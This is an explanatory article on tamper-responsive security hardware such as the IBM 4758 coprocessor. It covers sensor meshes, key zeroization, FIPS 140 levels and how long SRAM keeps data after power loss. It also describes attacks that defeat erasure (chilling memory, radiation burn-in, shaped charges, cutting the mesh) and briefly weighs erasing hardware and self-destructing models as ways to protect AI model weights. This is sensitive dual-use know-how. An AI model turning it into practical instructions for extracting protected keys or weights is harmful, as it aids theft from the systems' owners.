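# Hardware that erases its secrets when attacked, the attacks that beat the erasure, and what both imply for self-destructing AI models

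## What is hardware that erases its own secrets, and why is erasure a race?

Tamper-responsive hardware is computing equipment that destroys the secrets inside it when its sensors detect an attack. The main example is the secure coprocessor, a small computer in a protected package that keeps cryptographic keys and runs code even in an attacker's hands. Its commercial form is the hardware security module (HSM), which banks use to generate and check customers' cash machine PINs. An action that the device takes by itself when it senses an attack is called a tamper response. The usual response is zeroization, which means erasing the keys so that nobody can recover them. The *zeroization* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary requires that no information about a key's value be recoverable afterwards. Several attacks on these devices work because some information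 survived the erasure.

These devices exist because a valuable key often has to be left with someone who would gain by reading it. *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1998) gives the example of an electronic wallet that stores a private key and a cash balance. The owner carries the wallet everywhere and also has the most to gain from extracting the key or raising the balance. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) describes the VISA security module, essentially a safe with a microcomputer inside, which was meant to keep PINs and their keys away from a bank's own programmers. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank could then claim that none of its staff could have learned the PIN.

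How much protection a device needs depends mostly on whether the attacker can be alone with it. Banks keep their modules in a watched computer room and control service visits, so fairly simple measures may be enough. A pay-TV smartcard needs more protection because it stays in the subscriber's house, and a determined subscriber can buy several.

### Evidence, resistance, detection and response

Smith and Weingart divide physical protection into four approaches, which products usually combine:

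- **Tamper evidence** leaves a lasting mark. One example is paint mixed with tiny capsules of a second colour, which bleeds when someone scratches it.
- **Tamper resistance** makes entry slow and difficult, as the thick steel case of a cash machine does.
- **Tamper detection** means that the device registers the intrusion, for instance through a sensor mesh, a grid of fine conductors around the electronics that a circuit monitors for cuts, shorts and changes in resistance.
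- **Tamper response** is what the device does next, such as erasing its keys.

The examples of bleeding paint and the steel case come from *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (Weingart, 2000), a survey of attacks and defences that groups detection and response together as the burglar-alarm approach. The US Department of Defense's *What Is Anti Tamper* has a similar list for weapons systems: deter, impede, detect and respond.

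Evidence of tampering alone does little to protect a key, because a thief can copy the key before an inspector notices the tampering. Somebody also has to inspect the device, and Smith and Weingart point out that the inspection may rely on the honesty of the person holding it, who may be the adversary. They also feared that a skilled attacker could reassemble a package well enough to fool trained analysts.

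The weakness of resistance is that it only delays an attacker. Weingart mentions thieves who overcame the size and weight of cash machines with towing chains and four-wheel-drive vehicles, and adds that the owner of a device that is only resistant may never learn of a break-in if it is done neatly. The delay is still useful if the device can respond during it. Smith and Weingart therefore combined the approaches, using tough materials to make penetration so awkward that an attacker would probably set off the sensors on the way in.

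### From weighted codebooks to lid switches

Long before computers, people protected keys by destroying them. Navies weighted their codebooks so that sailors could throw them overboard before capture, and printers used water-soluble ink for some codes. Ross Anderson's later textbook chapter, also titled *Tamper Resistance*, adds the dispatch boxes of British ministers' aides, which were lined with lead so they would sink, and Russian one-time pads (sheets of random key used only once) on cellulose nitrate, which burned furiously. One American wartime cipher machine came with self-destruct charges of thermite, which burns hot enough to melt steel.

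All of these depended on an operator who had some warning and kept calm. Enemies often captured key material by surprise, so designers tried to take the operator out of the process. They built some mechanical cipher machines so that opening the case erased the key settings, and did the same with early electronic machines.

The practice of erasing secrets under attack spread to commercial devices. In the 1970s Mikhail Atalla had the idea of a sealed cryptographic module for managing bank PINs. Banks came to prefer separate hardware because they expected commercial operating systems to remain too weak to protect PINs from insiders. In the early modules, the power supply to the key memory ran through switches on the lid, so lifting the lid cut the power and erased the keys. This also happened when maintenance crews opened the lid to change the batteries, and the bank's key custodians then had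 to load the keys again.

A lid switch detects only the opening of the lid, so an attacker could cut through the side of the casing instead. Manufacturers responded by adding light sensors and tilt switches. Service engineers were harder to defend against because they had a legitimate reason to open the box, and could disable the sensors on one visit and collect the keys on the next. Both problems pushed designers towards enclosing the whole device in sensors that nobody can service. IBM's 4758 coprocessor later used this approach to meet the highest level of the US government standard.

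### Which memory to erase, and why a short key is enough

Cutting the power erases a key only if the memory needs power to hold it. Static RAM (SRAM) stores each bit in a loop of transistors that keeps its state while it has power. Dynamic RAM (DRAM) stores each bit as charge on a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the circuitry has to refresh it many times a second. Both kinds lose their contents when they lose power, though not instantly. Flash memory holds charge on an insulated gate for years without power.

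That makes flash useful for storage but hard to erase in an emergency. Smith and Weingart note that flash erases a whole sector at a time and far more slowly than RAM accepts a new value. Erasure also takes energy, which an attacker can withhold. Early pay-TV smartcards kept their settings in EEPROM, a close relative of flash, and received the relatively high voltage needed to change them through a dedicated contact. Anderson and Kuhn report that subscribers taped over that contact so the broadcaster's signals could no longer switch off channels they had stopped paying for.

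Unlike memory that needs power to be erased, static memory (SRAM) loses its contents when the power is cut. Designers of secure coprocessors therefore keep keys in battery-backed SRAM, where a battery preserves them while the device is off. These devices usually have only a small amount of it, which is enough to hold the keys.

A device can protect a very large file with a very small secret, the key, by encrypting the file. The resulting ciphertext is useless without the key, so destroying the key makes every copy of the file unreadable, wherever it is stored. *A Revocable Backup System* (Boneh and Lipton, 1996) applied this to backup tapes. An institution that stored monthly tapes in a cellar could hardly fetch every tape to delete one file. The system therefore encrypted each file that might need deleting under its own random key before writing it to tape. Erasing that key made the file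 unreadable on every tape, without anyone having to mount one.

Erasing only the key is much faster than overwriting the data. A 256-bit key occupies 32 bytes, while overwriting a one-terabyte file at a gigabyte per second would take about seventeen minutes, far too long for a device under attack. This method is called cryptographic erase, and Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, a draft for NIST, say it typically takes a fraction of a second. NIST (2025) kept the method in the final guide that September. Smith and Weingart's coprocessor also uses it, keeping keys in the battery-backed memory and ciphertext in flash or even on the host computer's disk, since the ciphertext is useless to an attacker without the keys.

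Cryptographic erase fails if any copy of the key survives. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against relying on it where the key has been backed up or lodged with a third party, unless the organisation is confident about how those copies were handled. They rule it out where sensitive data reached the storage device before encryption was switched on. Boneh and Lipton's design had the same problem with surviving copies, because its file of keys also needed a backup, and an old copy on tape would have made every deleted file recoverable. They therefore encrypted the key file under a new master key at each backup and discarded the previous master key. The design still depends on erasing that one short secret.

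### The race

Erasing that secret takes time, and so does stealing it. Take as time zero the moment when the attack first disturbs something a sensor could register. Three delays follow on the defender's side. *D* is the time until the circuitry recognises an intrusion, *R* the time from then until it has cut the memory's power, and *M* the time the memory's contents take to decay beyond recovery. On the other side, *A* is the time the attacker needs, counted from the same moment, to read the memory or to secure its power. Securing the power is enough to win, because SRAM with a steady supply keeps its contents and the attacker can then read them at leisure. The defender wins if

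*D* + *R* + *M* < *A*

The following numbers are invented, and round, to show how the terms interact.

| Case | Detection (*D*) | Response (*R*) | Decay (*M*) | Defender's total | Attacker needs (*A*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory at room temperature | 1 ms | 1 ms | 100 ms | 0.102 s | 10 s | Key erased |
| Memory already chilled | 1 ms | 1 ms | 60 s | about 60 s | 10 s | Key stolen |
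| Intrusion misses every sensor | never | never | never starts | no limit | 1 hour | Key stolen |

In the first case the defender has a margin of nearly a hundred to one. In the second the attacker wins only because cold slows the memory's decay; the electronics react as fast as before. Making them a thousand times faster would not help, because they account for only two milliseconds of the sixty seconds that erasure takes. A temperature sensor does help, by triggering the erasure while the memory is still warm enough to decay in a tenth of a second. The third case is not a race, so the attacker can work slowly. Weingart describes a "brain surgery" attack, in which the attacker patiently removes material with a hand knife, and considers it much more effective than people might think.

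An attacker can also target *R*. Weingart's survey suggests that this could be done with a shaped charge, an explosive that drives a narrow jet at speeds approaching 25,000 feet per second. The jet would cross a centimetre in a little over a microsecond and could disable the erasing circuit before it had removed the energy from the memory. The contents would then fade only at their natural rate. Weingart estimated that this could leave the attacker between a few seconds and a minute to finish entering the package and reconnect power. The survey describes the attack as technically possible but reports no trial of it. Still, it shows why a quick alarm is not sufficient if the alarm and the erasing circuit cannot survive the initial attack.

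The inequality also explains why these devices sometimes erase their secrets when no one is attacking them, which annoys their owners. Waiting to see whether an intrusion was serious would add to the time a device takes to respond. Smith and Weingart therefore accept that their coprocessor wipes itself after cold storage or a botched battery change.

The formula treats decay as complete at a definite moment, but a key that has sat in the same cells for years can leave a lasting physical trace, or imprint. How long data persists varies between chips and has to be measured. The formula also doesn't cover an attacker who gets the keys through a flaw in the device's software and never touches the package. There is also a slower contest between designers and attackers. Smith and Weingart wrote that no provably tamper-proof system exists, and they expected attackers' tools to keep improving along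 with the designs.

### Who the attacker is

The value of *A* depends on who is attacking. In 1991, IBM engineers proposed three classes of attacker in a paper that accompanied the company's 4753 security processor, and the field still uses them. Class I attackers are clever outsiders with limited knowledge of the system and only moderately sophisticated equipment, so they tend to exploit existing weaknesses instead of creating new ones. Class II attackers are knowledgeable insiders with specialised training and experience, potential access to most of the system, and often very good instruments. Class III attackers are funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists, pay for the most advanced analysis tools and recruit Class II attackers as needed. According to Anderson's chapter *Tamper Resistance*, a typical microcontroller is designed to stop the first class, the early 4753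 the second, and the 4758 the third.

The boundaries between these classes of attacker have since blurred. Anderson and Kuhn noted in 1996 that the ion-beam machines used to rewire chips cost several million dollars, but attackers on a small budget could rent time on one. They spent US$30 at a pharmacy on everything they needed to expose a working smartcard chip. Anderson's chapter counts commercial competitors and university teams among today's Class III attackers. The classes still describe attackers' skill and money fairly well, but they are a poor guide to the equipment an attacker can get.

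An attacker's chances depend on the number of devices available as well as on skill. Anderson and Kuhn assume that an attacker can obtain several examples of the target device. Zeroization wipes the keys only in the device under attack, and an attacker who loses the race on that device still learns where its sensors were. If all the devices hold the same secret, the attacker needs to succeed on only one.

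### From keys to AI models

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model only through a service, or it can publish them as an open-weight model that anyone can download, copy and modify. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It costs far less than the original training and can restore a harmful ability that the developer tried to suppress. Two proposals would apply tamper response to models. One puts the weights, or the key that decrypts them, inside hardware that erases them under attack. The other is a self-destructing model, trained so that fine-tuning it for a harmful purpose fails or ruins its general ability. The question is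 whether either could defeat a capable attacker, since attackers have beaten erasing hardware and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can keep a spare copy.

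## How does a secure coprocessor detect an intrusion and wipe its keys?

The IBM 4758 is a good example of how a secure coprocessor responds to an attack, because its designers published how it works and a university team spent years trying to break it. It went on sale in August 1997 as a card that plugs into a computer's expansion slot. The card is itself a small computer, with a 486 processor like those in desktop machines of the period, chips that speed up encryption, 4 megabytes of working memory and 2 megabytes of flash.

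### From the metal case to the key memory

Someone breaking into the card first meets a grounded metal shield. The shield makes drilling harder, but its main purpose is to keep out electrical interference and weaken the stray signals that an eavesdropper might use to work out what the card is doing. Potting, a hard filler that sets around the electronics, lies under the shield, followed by the sensor mesh, an inner cover and the circuit board. Weingart's slides, *The IBM 4758 Secure Cryptographic Coprocessor Hardware Architecture and Physical Security*, show this order in a cutaway drawing. Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* also describes aluminium shielding inside the mesh, so an attacker who wanted to cut a slot in that shielding to act as an antenna would have to get through the mesh first.

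The mesh is a flexible sheet carrying thin conducting lines, which Smith and Weingart wrapped around the inner package like gift paper. The card needs power and data, but an ordinary connector would have left an opening, so they ran a thin, flexible cable out between the folds. Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge in *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (2001) that sealing the package this tightly also traps heat, which limits how fast the components can run.

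The monitoring circuit sits inside the package. Because the mesh has several layers, the circuit also reacts if a tool presses one layer into contact with another. It has to work constantly, even when the card is in a box on a shelf, so it runs on the same small battery as the key memory. Weingart's slides list the limited battery power as one of the design's difficulties.

The 4758 keeps its keys in battery-backed SRAM, which is split into two parts. The card's operating system manages one part and stores the applications' secrets there. The other part holds the secrets of the card's built-in firmware, and only a small separate "guardian" processor can reach it. A tamper signal clears both parts, along with the card's ordinary working memory. It doesn't clear the flash, because the card stores private data there only as ciphertext. Dyer and colleagues assumed that an attacker willing to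 destroy the card could read anything in flash.

Nothing monitors the potting itself, so an attacker can scrape at it for days without triggering the erasure. An attacker who can also find the lines of the mesh without damaging them may never trigger it. The mesh's materials therefore matter as much as the speed of the electronics behind it.

### From nichrome wire to a mesh that resembles its potting

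IBM began working on such devices in 1983, partly as research into preventing software piracy. An early prototype, µABYSS, had loops of 40-gauge nichrome wire, about 0.08 mm thick, wound loosely around the electronics and set in epoxy. Milling, etching or burning through the epoxy was supposed to break the wire, which would erase the keys.

Nichrome, the alloy in many heating elements, has high electrical resistance. In his survey, Weingart recommends high-resistance wire because the monitoring circuit can then detect small changes in resistance as well as complete breaks. He also recommends folding the wire back on itself before winding it. If a wire makes a hundred turns around a package in a simple coil, a tool that joins two neighbouring turns bypasses one turn and lowers the resistance by 1%. If the wire is folded first, each stretch of the outward half lies beside a stretch of the return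 half, so a short between neighbours bypasses half the wire on average, which is much easier to detect.

Wire embedded in epoxy is vulnerable because the two materials are so different. Slow sandblasting wears away the epoxy but leaves the wire exposed, and the attacker can then bridge a section of it with another conductor and cut it without breaking the circuit. Anderson reports that Sergei Skorobogatov used acid etching and masking in 2018 to expose a working, battery-powered chip behind such wires in a Vasco Digipass 270, a device for logging in to bank accounts. Copper tracks on a rigid circuit board are cheaper than wire but also vulnerable. Their even spacing lets an attacker who has found one predict where the others are, and an attacker can easily attach a wire to the copper and feed the monitoring circuit a false signal.

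IBM's 4753, launched in 1991, replaced the wire with a membrane printed in conductive ink, surrounded by a tougher material of similar chemistry. The 4758 took this further. Its membrane has four overlapping zigzag patterns, and the lines are a conductive version of a plastic much like the potting around them. (Anderson says the sheet is urethane; Weingart's survey describes conductive organic lines on polyester.)

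Because of this resemblance, someone scraping with a knife gets no warning from colour or texture that a line is near. A solvent that removes the potting will probably attack the lines too, causing a break or a short. Even an attacker who finds a line intact will have trouble connecting to it reliably, because it is a soft, narrow strip of plastic rather than a metal wire. The sheet's surface is also uneven under the hard potting, so a machine cutting to a fixed depth is likely to go too deep somewhere.

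Smith and Weingart also rely on repetition. An attacker has to repeat delicate work at each layer, with a low chance of success each time, while working through earlier layers that may still be active. With a 30% chance at each of four layers, an attacker would get through all of them less than 1% of the time, assuming that success at one layer doesn't help with the next. It probably does help, and an attacker with several cards can practise, so layers add less protection than this calculation implies.

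A mesh like this also has to be manufacturable. According to Weingart's slides, the older designs "were not good enough, or were not manufacturable". Smith, Perez and colleagues (1999) found in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* that learning to build the package on a production line was at least as complex as designing it.

### The response, step by step

When the monitoring circuit detects an intrusion, it switches the SRAM's power pin from the supply to ground, a connection called a crowbar. The memory's contents start to decay only after the voltage falls, and grounding the pin lowers it much faster than disconnecting the battery would. A circuit board stores charge, and idle SRAM draws so little current that the stored charge can keep it powered. Suppose the supply line has a 10-microfarad capacitor charged to 3 volts and the memory draws one microampere.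 The voltage would take about 27 seconds to fall to 0.3 volts after a simple disconnection, but about 23 microseconds with a one-ohm path to ground.

At the same moment, the circuit electrically disconnects all the memory's data, address and control lines by putting them into a high-impedance state. A memory chip can draw current through its signal pins as well as its power pin. If another chip were still holding those lines at a high voltage, or an attacker had connected a supply to them, enough current might leak in to preserve the keys even with the power pin grounded.

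The circuit also holds the rest of the card in reset, so the processor can't do anything with secrets left in its registers. Even if someone later got the card running again, perhaps with the same application software, it could not pass as a genuine 4758, because the private key it used to prove its identity was in the memory that the crowbar cleared.

None of these steps uses the card's main processor or its software. Dyer and colleagues considered a software response unreliable and too slow. The processor may be one of the first things an attack damages, and it has no power when the host computer is off, whereas the monitoring circuit runs on a battery. Smith and Weingart chose the crowbar partly because it works even if the processor fails before it can overwrite the memory. IBM sold the 4758 as a platform for other companies' programs, and its designers also assumed that any replaceable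 layer of software might be faulty or malicious.

### Three ways to erase a memory

In his survey, Weingart compares three ways to erase memory: grounding its power supply, overwriting it with new values, and physically destroying it.

| Method | Speed | Power needed | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power drop with a crowbar | The voltage falls almost at once; the contents then decay at a rate that depends on temperature | Almost none, only enough to operate a switch | Good, if sensors guard against cold and radiation and the device regularly changes the stored values |
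| Overwriting | Slower, since a circuit has to write to every cell, often several times | A working supply until the last write finishes | Good if it finishes, but an attack may cut the power first |
| Physical destruction | Depends on the mechanism | Enough to trigger it, if the destructive energy is chemical | The only method Weingart considers completely reliable |

Overwriting was the most widely accepted erasure method in government specifications, usually with several passes of all zeros and then all ones. Weingart thought random values might work better, though nobody had shown this, and generating them would take longer. His main objection to overwriting was that nobody can guarantee power for it in a catastrophe. Smith and colleagues came to the same conclusion for the 4758.

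Chilled SRAM keeps its contents for a while after the crowbar cuts its power, but according to Weingart, overwriting still erases them. X-rays can burn the contents into the memory so firmly that neither method removes them.

Weingart writes that someone looking at the surface of a sealed metal chip package would barely notice the chip being destroyed inside. Anderson describes military devices whose memory chips sit in steel cans with a thermite charge, measured to destroy the chip without letting gas escape from the can. Most commercial buyers would not want an incendiary charge in their server rooms, and Weingart says designers usually reserve this method for the most sensitive uses.

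The objection to overwriting is weaker for IBM's more recent cards. IBM's security policy for the 4770 coprocessor (2023) describes a high-speed erasable memory for the most important keys. When the card detects tampering, a dedicated controller overwrites this memory with zeros or random values in less than a millisecond, without involving the firmware. The objection was strongest when a general-purpose processor had to clear a large memory during an attack, whereas here a separate circuit has only a small key store to clear.

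### Sensors that protect the erasure

An attacker who knows about the crowbar may try to make it ineffective before touching the mesh, for example by cooling the device. Smith and Weingart warn that at low temperatures SRAM can keep its data even with its power pin shorted to ground. The 4758 therefore has a sensor that triggers the erasure if the temperature falls below a preset level.

Radiation can also make SRAM retain its data, and it may disrupt the erasing circuit. A sensor on the 4758 detects significant levels of radiation and triggers the same response. According to Weingart's survey, this protection is imperfect because cheap sensors measure the intensity of radiation at each moment, not the total dose. An attacker could therefore expose the memory for a long time at a level just below the alarm threshold and still burn in a key that never changes. Sensors that add up the total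 dose would solve this, but in 2000 Weingart knew of none that were small, cheap and low-power enough. The 4758's software also inverts the stored bits from time to time, mainly to prevent the slower imprinting that happens even without radiation.

Abnormal voltages can make the erasing circuit fail or make memory keep data it should lose. They can also make a processor misread its instructions and leak a secret. Clock pulses that arrive too quickly, too slowly or not at all can do the same, so the 4758 generates its own internal clock signals.

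A card that wiped its keys whenever one of these readings looked odd would erase itself in normal use. Every time someone switches off the host computer, the supply voltage passes through a range in which the processor can't work properly. Weingart's solution was an "operating envelope", a set of limits on temperature and voltage within which the designer knows the circuit is safe. When conditions leave the envelope, the device stops and waits if the change is harmless, but wipes its keys if the change threatens the secrets or the device's ability to erase them.

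In the 4758, low supply voltage holds the processor in reset, while voltage above the specified maximum counts as tampering. Heat stops the processor at one limit and wipes the keys at a higher one. A weak battery produces a warning, but a failed one triggers the tamper response, since the same battery powers the sensors. IBM's policy for the 4770 gives the actual thresholds for the newer card:

| Condition | Card stops but keeps its keys | Card wipes its keys |
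|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | Below 0 °C | Below −38 °C |
| High temperature | Above 83 °C | Above 90 °C |
| Low voltage | 5-volt supply below 4.76 V | Battery below 2.4 V |
| High voltage | 5-volt supply above 5.89 V | 5-volt supply above 6.28 V, or 3.3-volt supply or battery above 4.2 V |
| Temperature changing too fast | – | Yes |
| Penetration of the mesh | – | Yes |

A wipe makes the 4770 permanently unusable because its startup code can't finish without the erased secrets. IBM's list of wipe triggers doesn't include radiation, which the 4758 guarded against.

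The 4770 keeps its keys down to −38 °C, although Anderson writes that below about −20 °C SRAM can hold its contents for several seconds without power. A crowbar alone would be risky between those temperatures, but the card has two other protections. Its controller overwrites the keys, which works on cold memory, and an attacker who chills the card suddenly may set off the alarm for rapid temperature change. The threshold is probably this low because a card that erased itself at −20 °C would often arrive unusable after a flight in a cold cargo hold.

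### What FIPS 140 requires

Buyers can't test any of this without destroying the product, so they rely on certificates. The main standard is FIPS 140, which the US government writes for cryptographic equipment. It runs the testing programme jointly with Canada. Testing began in 1994 under the first version, FIPS 140-1. Independent laboratories examine each product, and the two governments review the results. A manufacturer can say that its product "complies" with the standard without any outside check, but can call it validated only if it has passed the tests.

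The standard has four levels, and a product's overall level is the lowest it earns in any category. Level 1 requires no physical security. Level 2 requires basic protection, such as seals that show tampering. Smith and colleagues describe Level 3 as requiring substantial physical security and strict handling of secrets. For example, nobody may load an unencrypted key through the connection that carries the card's ordinary traffic. According to Anderson, the middle of the scale meant setting the device's core in a solid block of hard, opaque material. An attacker would have to cut or drill through it, which a guard might notice and which would at least leave visible damage.

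Anderson doubts that this is enough if an expert has even a short time alone with the device. A patient attacker can scrape away the potting with a knife and place a probe on a chip. A minimum-wage guard is unlikely to know which of an engineer's tools are legitimate.

At Level 4 the device has to withstand any physical attack the laboratory chooses to try. As Smith and colleagues describe the time requirement, the device must zeroize its secrets before the attack exposes them. A fixed limit in milliseconds would mean little without knowing how fast the attacker is. Level 4 also covers environmental attacks. The manufacturer can either add sensors and circuits that respond when temperature or voltage leaves the safe range (environmental failure protection), or have the laboratory test exhaustively that no such condition makes the device unsafe (environmental failure testing). Smith and colleagues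 thought exhaustive testing impractical for anything with more than one complex component, so the 4758 has the protection circuits.

The gap between Levels 3 and 4 is large because the standard left out two levels between them. IBM engineers had proposed six levels, and the standard adopted the first three as Levels 1 to 3 and the sixth as Level 4. Anderson says that experts often found Level 3 devices easy to attack, and that many of the better commercial products from the 1990s to 2019 aimed for an unofficial "level 3.5".

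IBM also sold a version of the 4758, the model 023, in which the main trigger for the tamper response was a contact on the cover instead of a conductive mesh. Cryptsoft's *Certificate 117*, a copy of the validation record, gives that model Level 3 for physical security, with an added note for environmental protection or testing.

### How the 4758 reached Level 4

No device had reached Level 4 before the 4758, so IBM, the laboratory and the government had to work out what some of the requirements meant. The hardest question was how large a hole an attacker could be allowed to make without setting off the alarm. Read literally, the standard required the device to detect holes of any size, and nobody could build or test such a device. After long negotiations, the parties agreed on a specification based on the best penetration technology available at the time. A Level 4 certificate therefore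 reflects the tools of its period, so Weingart's survey recommends repeating such evaluations periodically.

Level 4 also requires a mathematical model of the device's internal software and a proof that the software remains secure within that model. Smith and colleagues checked the proof with a computer program because they worried that a proof by hand might miss errors. They had to model events such as a power failure or a tamper response at any point while the software was running. The documentation for the whole validation came to nearly 1,000 pages.

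According to Cryptsoft's copy of the record, the certificate (number 35) covers only the 4758 with Miniboot layers 0 and 1, the lowest layers of its software. It does not cover the banking application that most customers ran on top, and researchers later extracted keys through that application without touching the package.

Anderson and his students put a lot of effort into attacking the 4758 between 2000 and 2005, and he writes that they never worked out how to defeat its physical protection. Their failure is better evidence of the device's security than the certificate alone, because they could try attacks the laboratory had not thought of. It is weaker evidence that the device would resist an intelligence agency, which would have more money and no reason to publish a success.

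### Today's standard and products

FIPS 140-2 replaced the first version in 2001 and kept the four levels. Its successor, FIPS 140-3, came into force in September 2019 after about a decade of argument. It takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790:2012 and its tests from ISO/IEC 24759:2017, with some refinements. Critics had complained that the older versions neglected software attacks and some methods of reading secrets from a device's power use and other emissions.

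NIST's Cryptographic Module Validation Program began accepting products for validation under FIPS 140-3 in September 2020, but it allowed US agencies to buy products with FIPS 140-2 certificates for new systems until 21 September 2026. Those certificates then moved to a "Historical" list, and agencies may now use the products only in existing systems.

This affects IBM's recent Level 4 cards. NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) lists the 4770 at Level 4 overall under FIPS 140-2, with the same September expiry date. The sec-certs record *IBM 4769-001 Cryptographic Coprocessor Security Module* lists the same level and date for the 4770's predecessor. The change of list doesn't make the cards easier to break into, but a federal agency building a new system needs a product validated under the current standard.

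Other leading products are validated at a lower level. In August 2026 Thales TCT, which supplies HSMs to the US government, released a version of its Luna T-Series validated under FIPS 140-3 at Level 3, according to Intelligence Community News' *Thales TCT's post quantum HSM achieves FIPS 140 3 Level 3*. A Level 3 module may still have a mesh and be able to erase its keys, but it has not been shown to withstand Level 4's open-ended attacks, so its owner has more reason to keep it in a guarded room.

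## How long do secrets stay readable after the power is cut or the memory is erased?

A crowbar can pull a memory's supply voltage down in microseconds, but the contents take longer to fade. Data remanence is the persistence of readable data after a memory loses power or is erased. It determines *M*, the decay time in the race between a device and its attacker. Researchers have seen data last from a few milliseconds to more than an hour. Some traces last far longer, because holding one key for years alters the transistors that store it and erasing flash can leave a little charge behind.

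### Why memory fades slowly, and more slowly in the cold

An SRAM cell is a loop of two inverters, circuits whose output is high when their input is low and the reverse. One point in the loop sits at a high voltage and its opposite at a low one, and this arrangement encodes the bit. While the chip has power, a transistor keeps replacing the charge that leaks from the high point. When the power goes, the leak continues and nothing replaces the charge. Hoque, Halseide and colleagues, in *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature*, estimate the decay time as

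*t* ≈ *C* · Δ*V* / *I*<sub>leak</sub> ∝ *C* · *V*<sub>dd</sub> · exp(*qV*<sub>th</sub> / *ηkT*)

Here *C* is the capacitance of the high point, Δ*V* is the voltage it can lose before the bit becomes unreadable, and *I*<sub>leak</sub> is the leakage current. *V*<sub>dd</sub> is the supply voltage, *V*<sub>th</sub> is the voltage at which a transistor switches on, and *T* is the absolute temperature. *q* (the charge of an electron) and *k* (Boltzmann's constant) are fixed, and *η* depends on how the transistor is built.

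The leakage consists of electrons with enough thermal energy to cross a transistor that is switched off, and far fewer electrons have that energy in the cold. Because temperature is in the exponent, moderate cooling reduces leakage greatly. With an illustrative threshold voltage of 0.5 volts and an illustrative *η* of 1.3, cooling a chip from 24 °C to −25 °C makes its data last about nineteen times as long. The real increase can be larger because a transistor's threshold voltage also rises as it cools.

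When power returns, decayed SRAM fills with much the same pattern of ones and zeros each time, because tiny differences between the two inverters in each cell push it towards one value or the other. About half the bits of a random key will match that pattern by chance, so an attacker who recovers a memory with 50% of its bits correct has learned nothing about the key.

DRAM loses its data because charge leaks from its capacitors. Computers refresh it every 32 or 64 milliseconds, which is often enough to preserve even the leakiest cells, since a single wrong bit could crash a program. Most cells hold their data for much longer, as *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) points out.

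### Eight chips and the −20 °C threshold

In the 1980s engineers found that the SRAM of the time held data noticeably longer below about −20 °C, so some designers built devices that treated any lower temperature as an attack. *Low temperature data remanence in static RAM* (Skorobogatov, 2002) tested whether newer chips behaved the same way.

He bought eight types of SRAM chip, made between 1987 and 2000, from an ordinary distributor. For each test he filled the chip with zeros or ones, cut its power for a set time, restored the power and counted the bits that had kept their value. He did this with the supply pin shorted to ground, as a crowbar circuit would do, and with the pin floating (connected to nothing). The table gives the retention times at room temperature and each chip's idle current.

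| Chip | Year | Idle current | Retention, pin grounded | Retention, pin floating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba TC5564 | 1989 | 1 nA | 3,519 ms | 13,100 ms |
| Dallas DS2064 | 1999 | 2 nA | 2,316 ms | 12,200 ms |
| Samsung K6T0808 | 2000 | 9 nA | 1,366 ms | 4,611 ms |
| NEC D4364C-15L | 1987 | 319 nA | 65 ms | 206 ms |
| Hyundai HY6264 | 1996 | 357 nA | 34 ms | 67 ms |
| Hyundai HY62256 | 1998 | 384 nA | 65 ms | 206 ms |
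| GoldStar GM76C88 | 1995 | 1,375 nA | 20 ms | 63 ms |
| NEC D4364C-15 | 1987 | 1,697 nA | 12 ms | 37 ms |

Grounding the pin cut every chip's retention time by a factor of two to about five, but three chips still held data for more than a second without cooling.

Those three also drew the least current. An idle SRAM chip draws current mainly to replace charge that leaks from its cells, and the same leakage erases the data once the power is off, so a chip that draws little current when idle also loses its data slowly. The Hyundai HY62256 holds data longer than the other Hyundai chip despite drawing slightly more current, because it has four times as many cells and each one leaks less.

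A secure coprocessor's battery has to power the key memory for years, which is a good reason to choose a low-power chip, but those chips also keep a key readable longest after the power is cut.

The −20 °C threshold failed because it reflected the behavior of particular chips from the 1980s. Several of the chips Skorobogatov tested held data for dangerously long periods above −20 °C, where an alarm set to that temperature would not have gone off. Others had to be cooled to −50 °C or below before they kept 80% of their data for a minute. He also writes that some chips retain data for a minute at room temperature, which is hard to reconcile with his table, where the longest time at that temperature is 13 seconds. Even 13 seconds is a long time for an attacker who has already got through the package.

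Retention also varied between versions of the same product from the same manufacturer, presumably because chip makers don't control it. *Tamper Resistance* warns that a coprocessor could pass a remanence test and then fail it with chips of the same make bought a year later. Skorobogatov recommends testing samples before choosing a chip. Testing every chip that way would take too long, but measuring each one's idle current is quick and would reveal those that hold data unusually long.

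### How much of a key is enough

An attacker doesn't need a perfect copy of the key. Suppose the memory yields a 128-bit key with 115 bits right and 13 wrong, and the attacker doesn't know which 13. The number of keys to try is the number of ways to choose 13 positions out of 128:

128! / (115! × 13!) ≈ 2.12 × 10<sup>17</sup> ≈ 2<sup>58</sup>

Skorobogatov imagined 10,000 computers, each testing a billion keys a second. They would test the whole list in about six hours. With only 103 bits right, the 25 errors leave about 2.51 × 10<sup>26</sup> candidates, or 2<sup>88</sup>, and the same computers would need roughly 800,000 years. Skorobogatov says that even a system a hundred times faster would take more than a million years, but his figures give about 8,000. He concluded that a memory should stay without power until at least 20% of its cells have changed.

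That rule assumes the errors could be anywhere, but an attacker may be able to tell where they are likely to be. Hoque and colleagues measured the decay time of individual cells twice, six months apart, and found a correlation of 97% to 98% between the two measurements. Someone who has the chip could therefore run the same test afterwards to learn which cells fade first. If that narrowed the 25 errors down to 25 doubtful positions, only 2<sup>25</sup> keys (about 34 million) would remain, and one of the computers Skorobogatov imagined could try them all in a fraction of a second.

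### Newer SRAM, and a five-microsecond wipe

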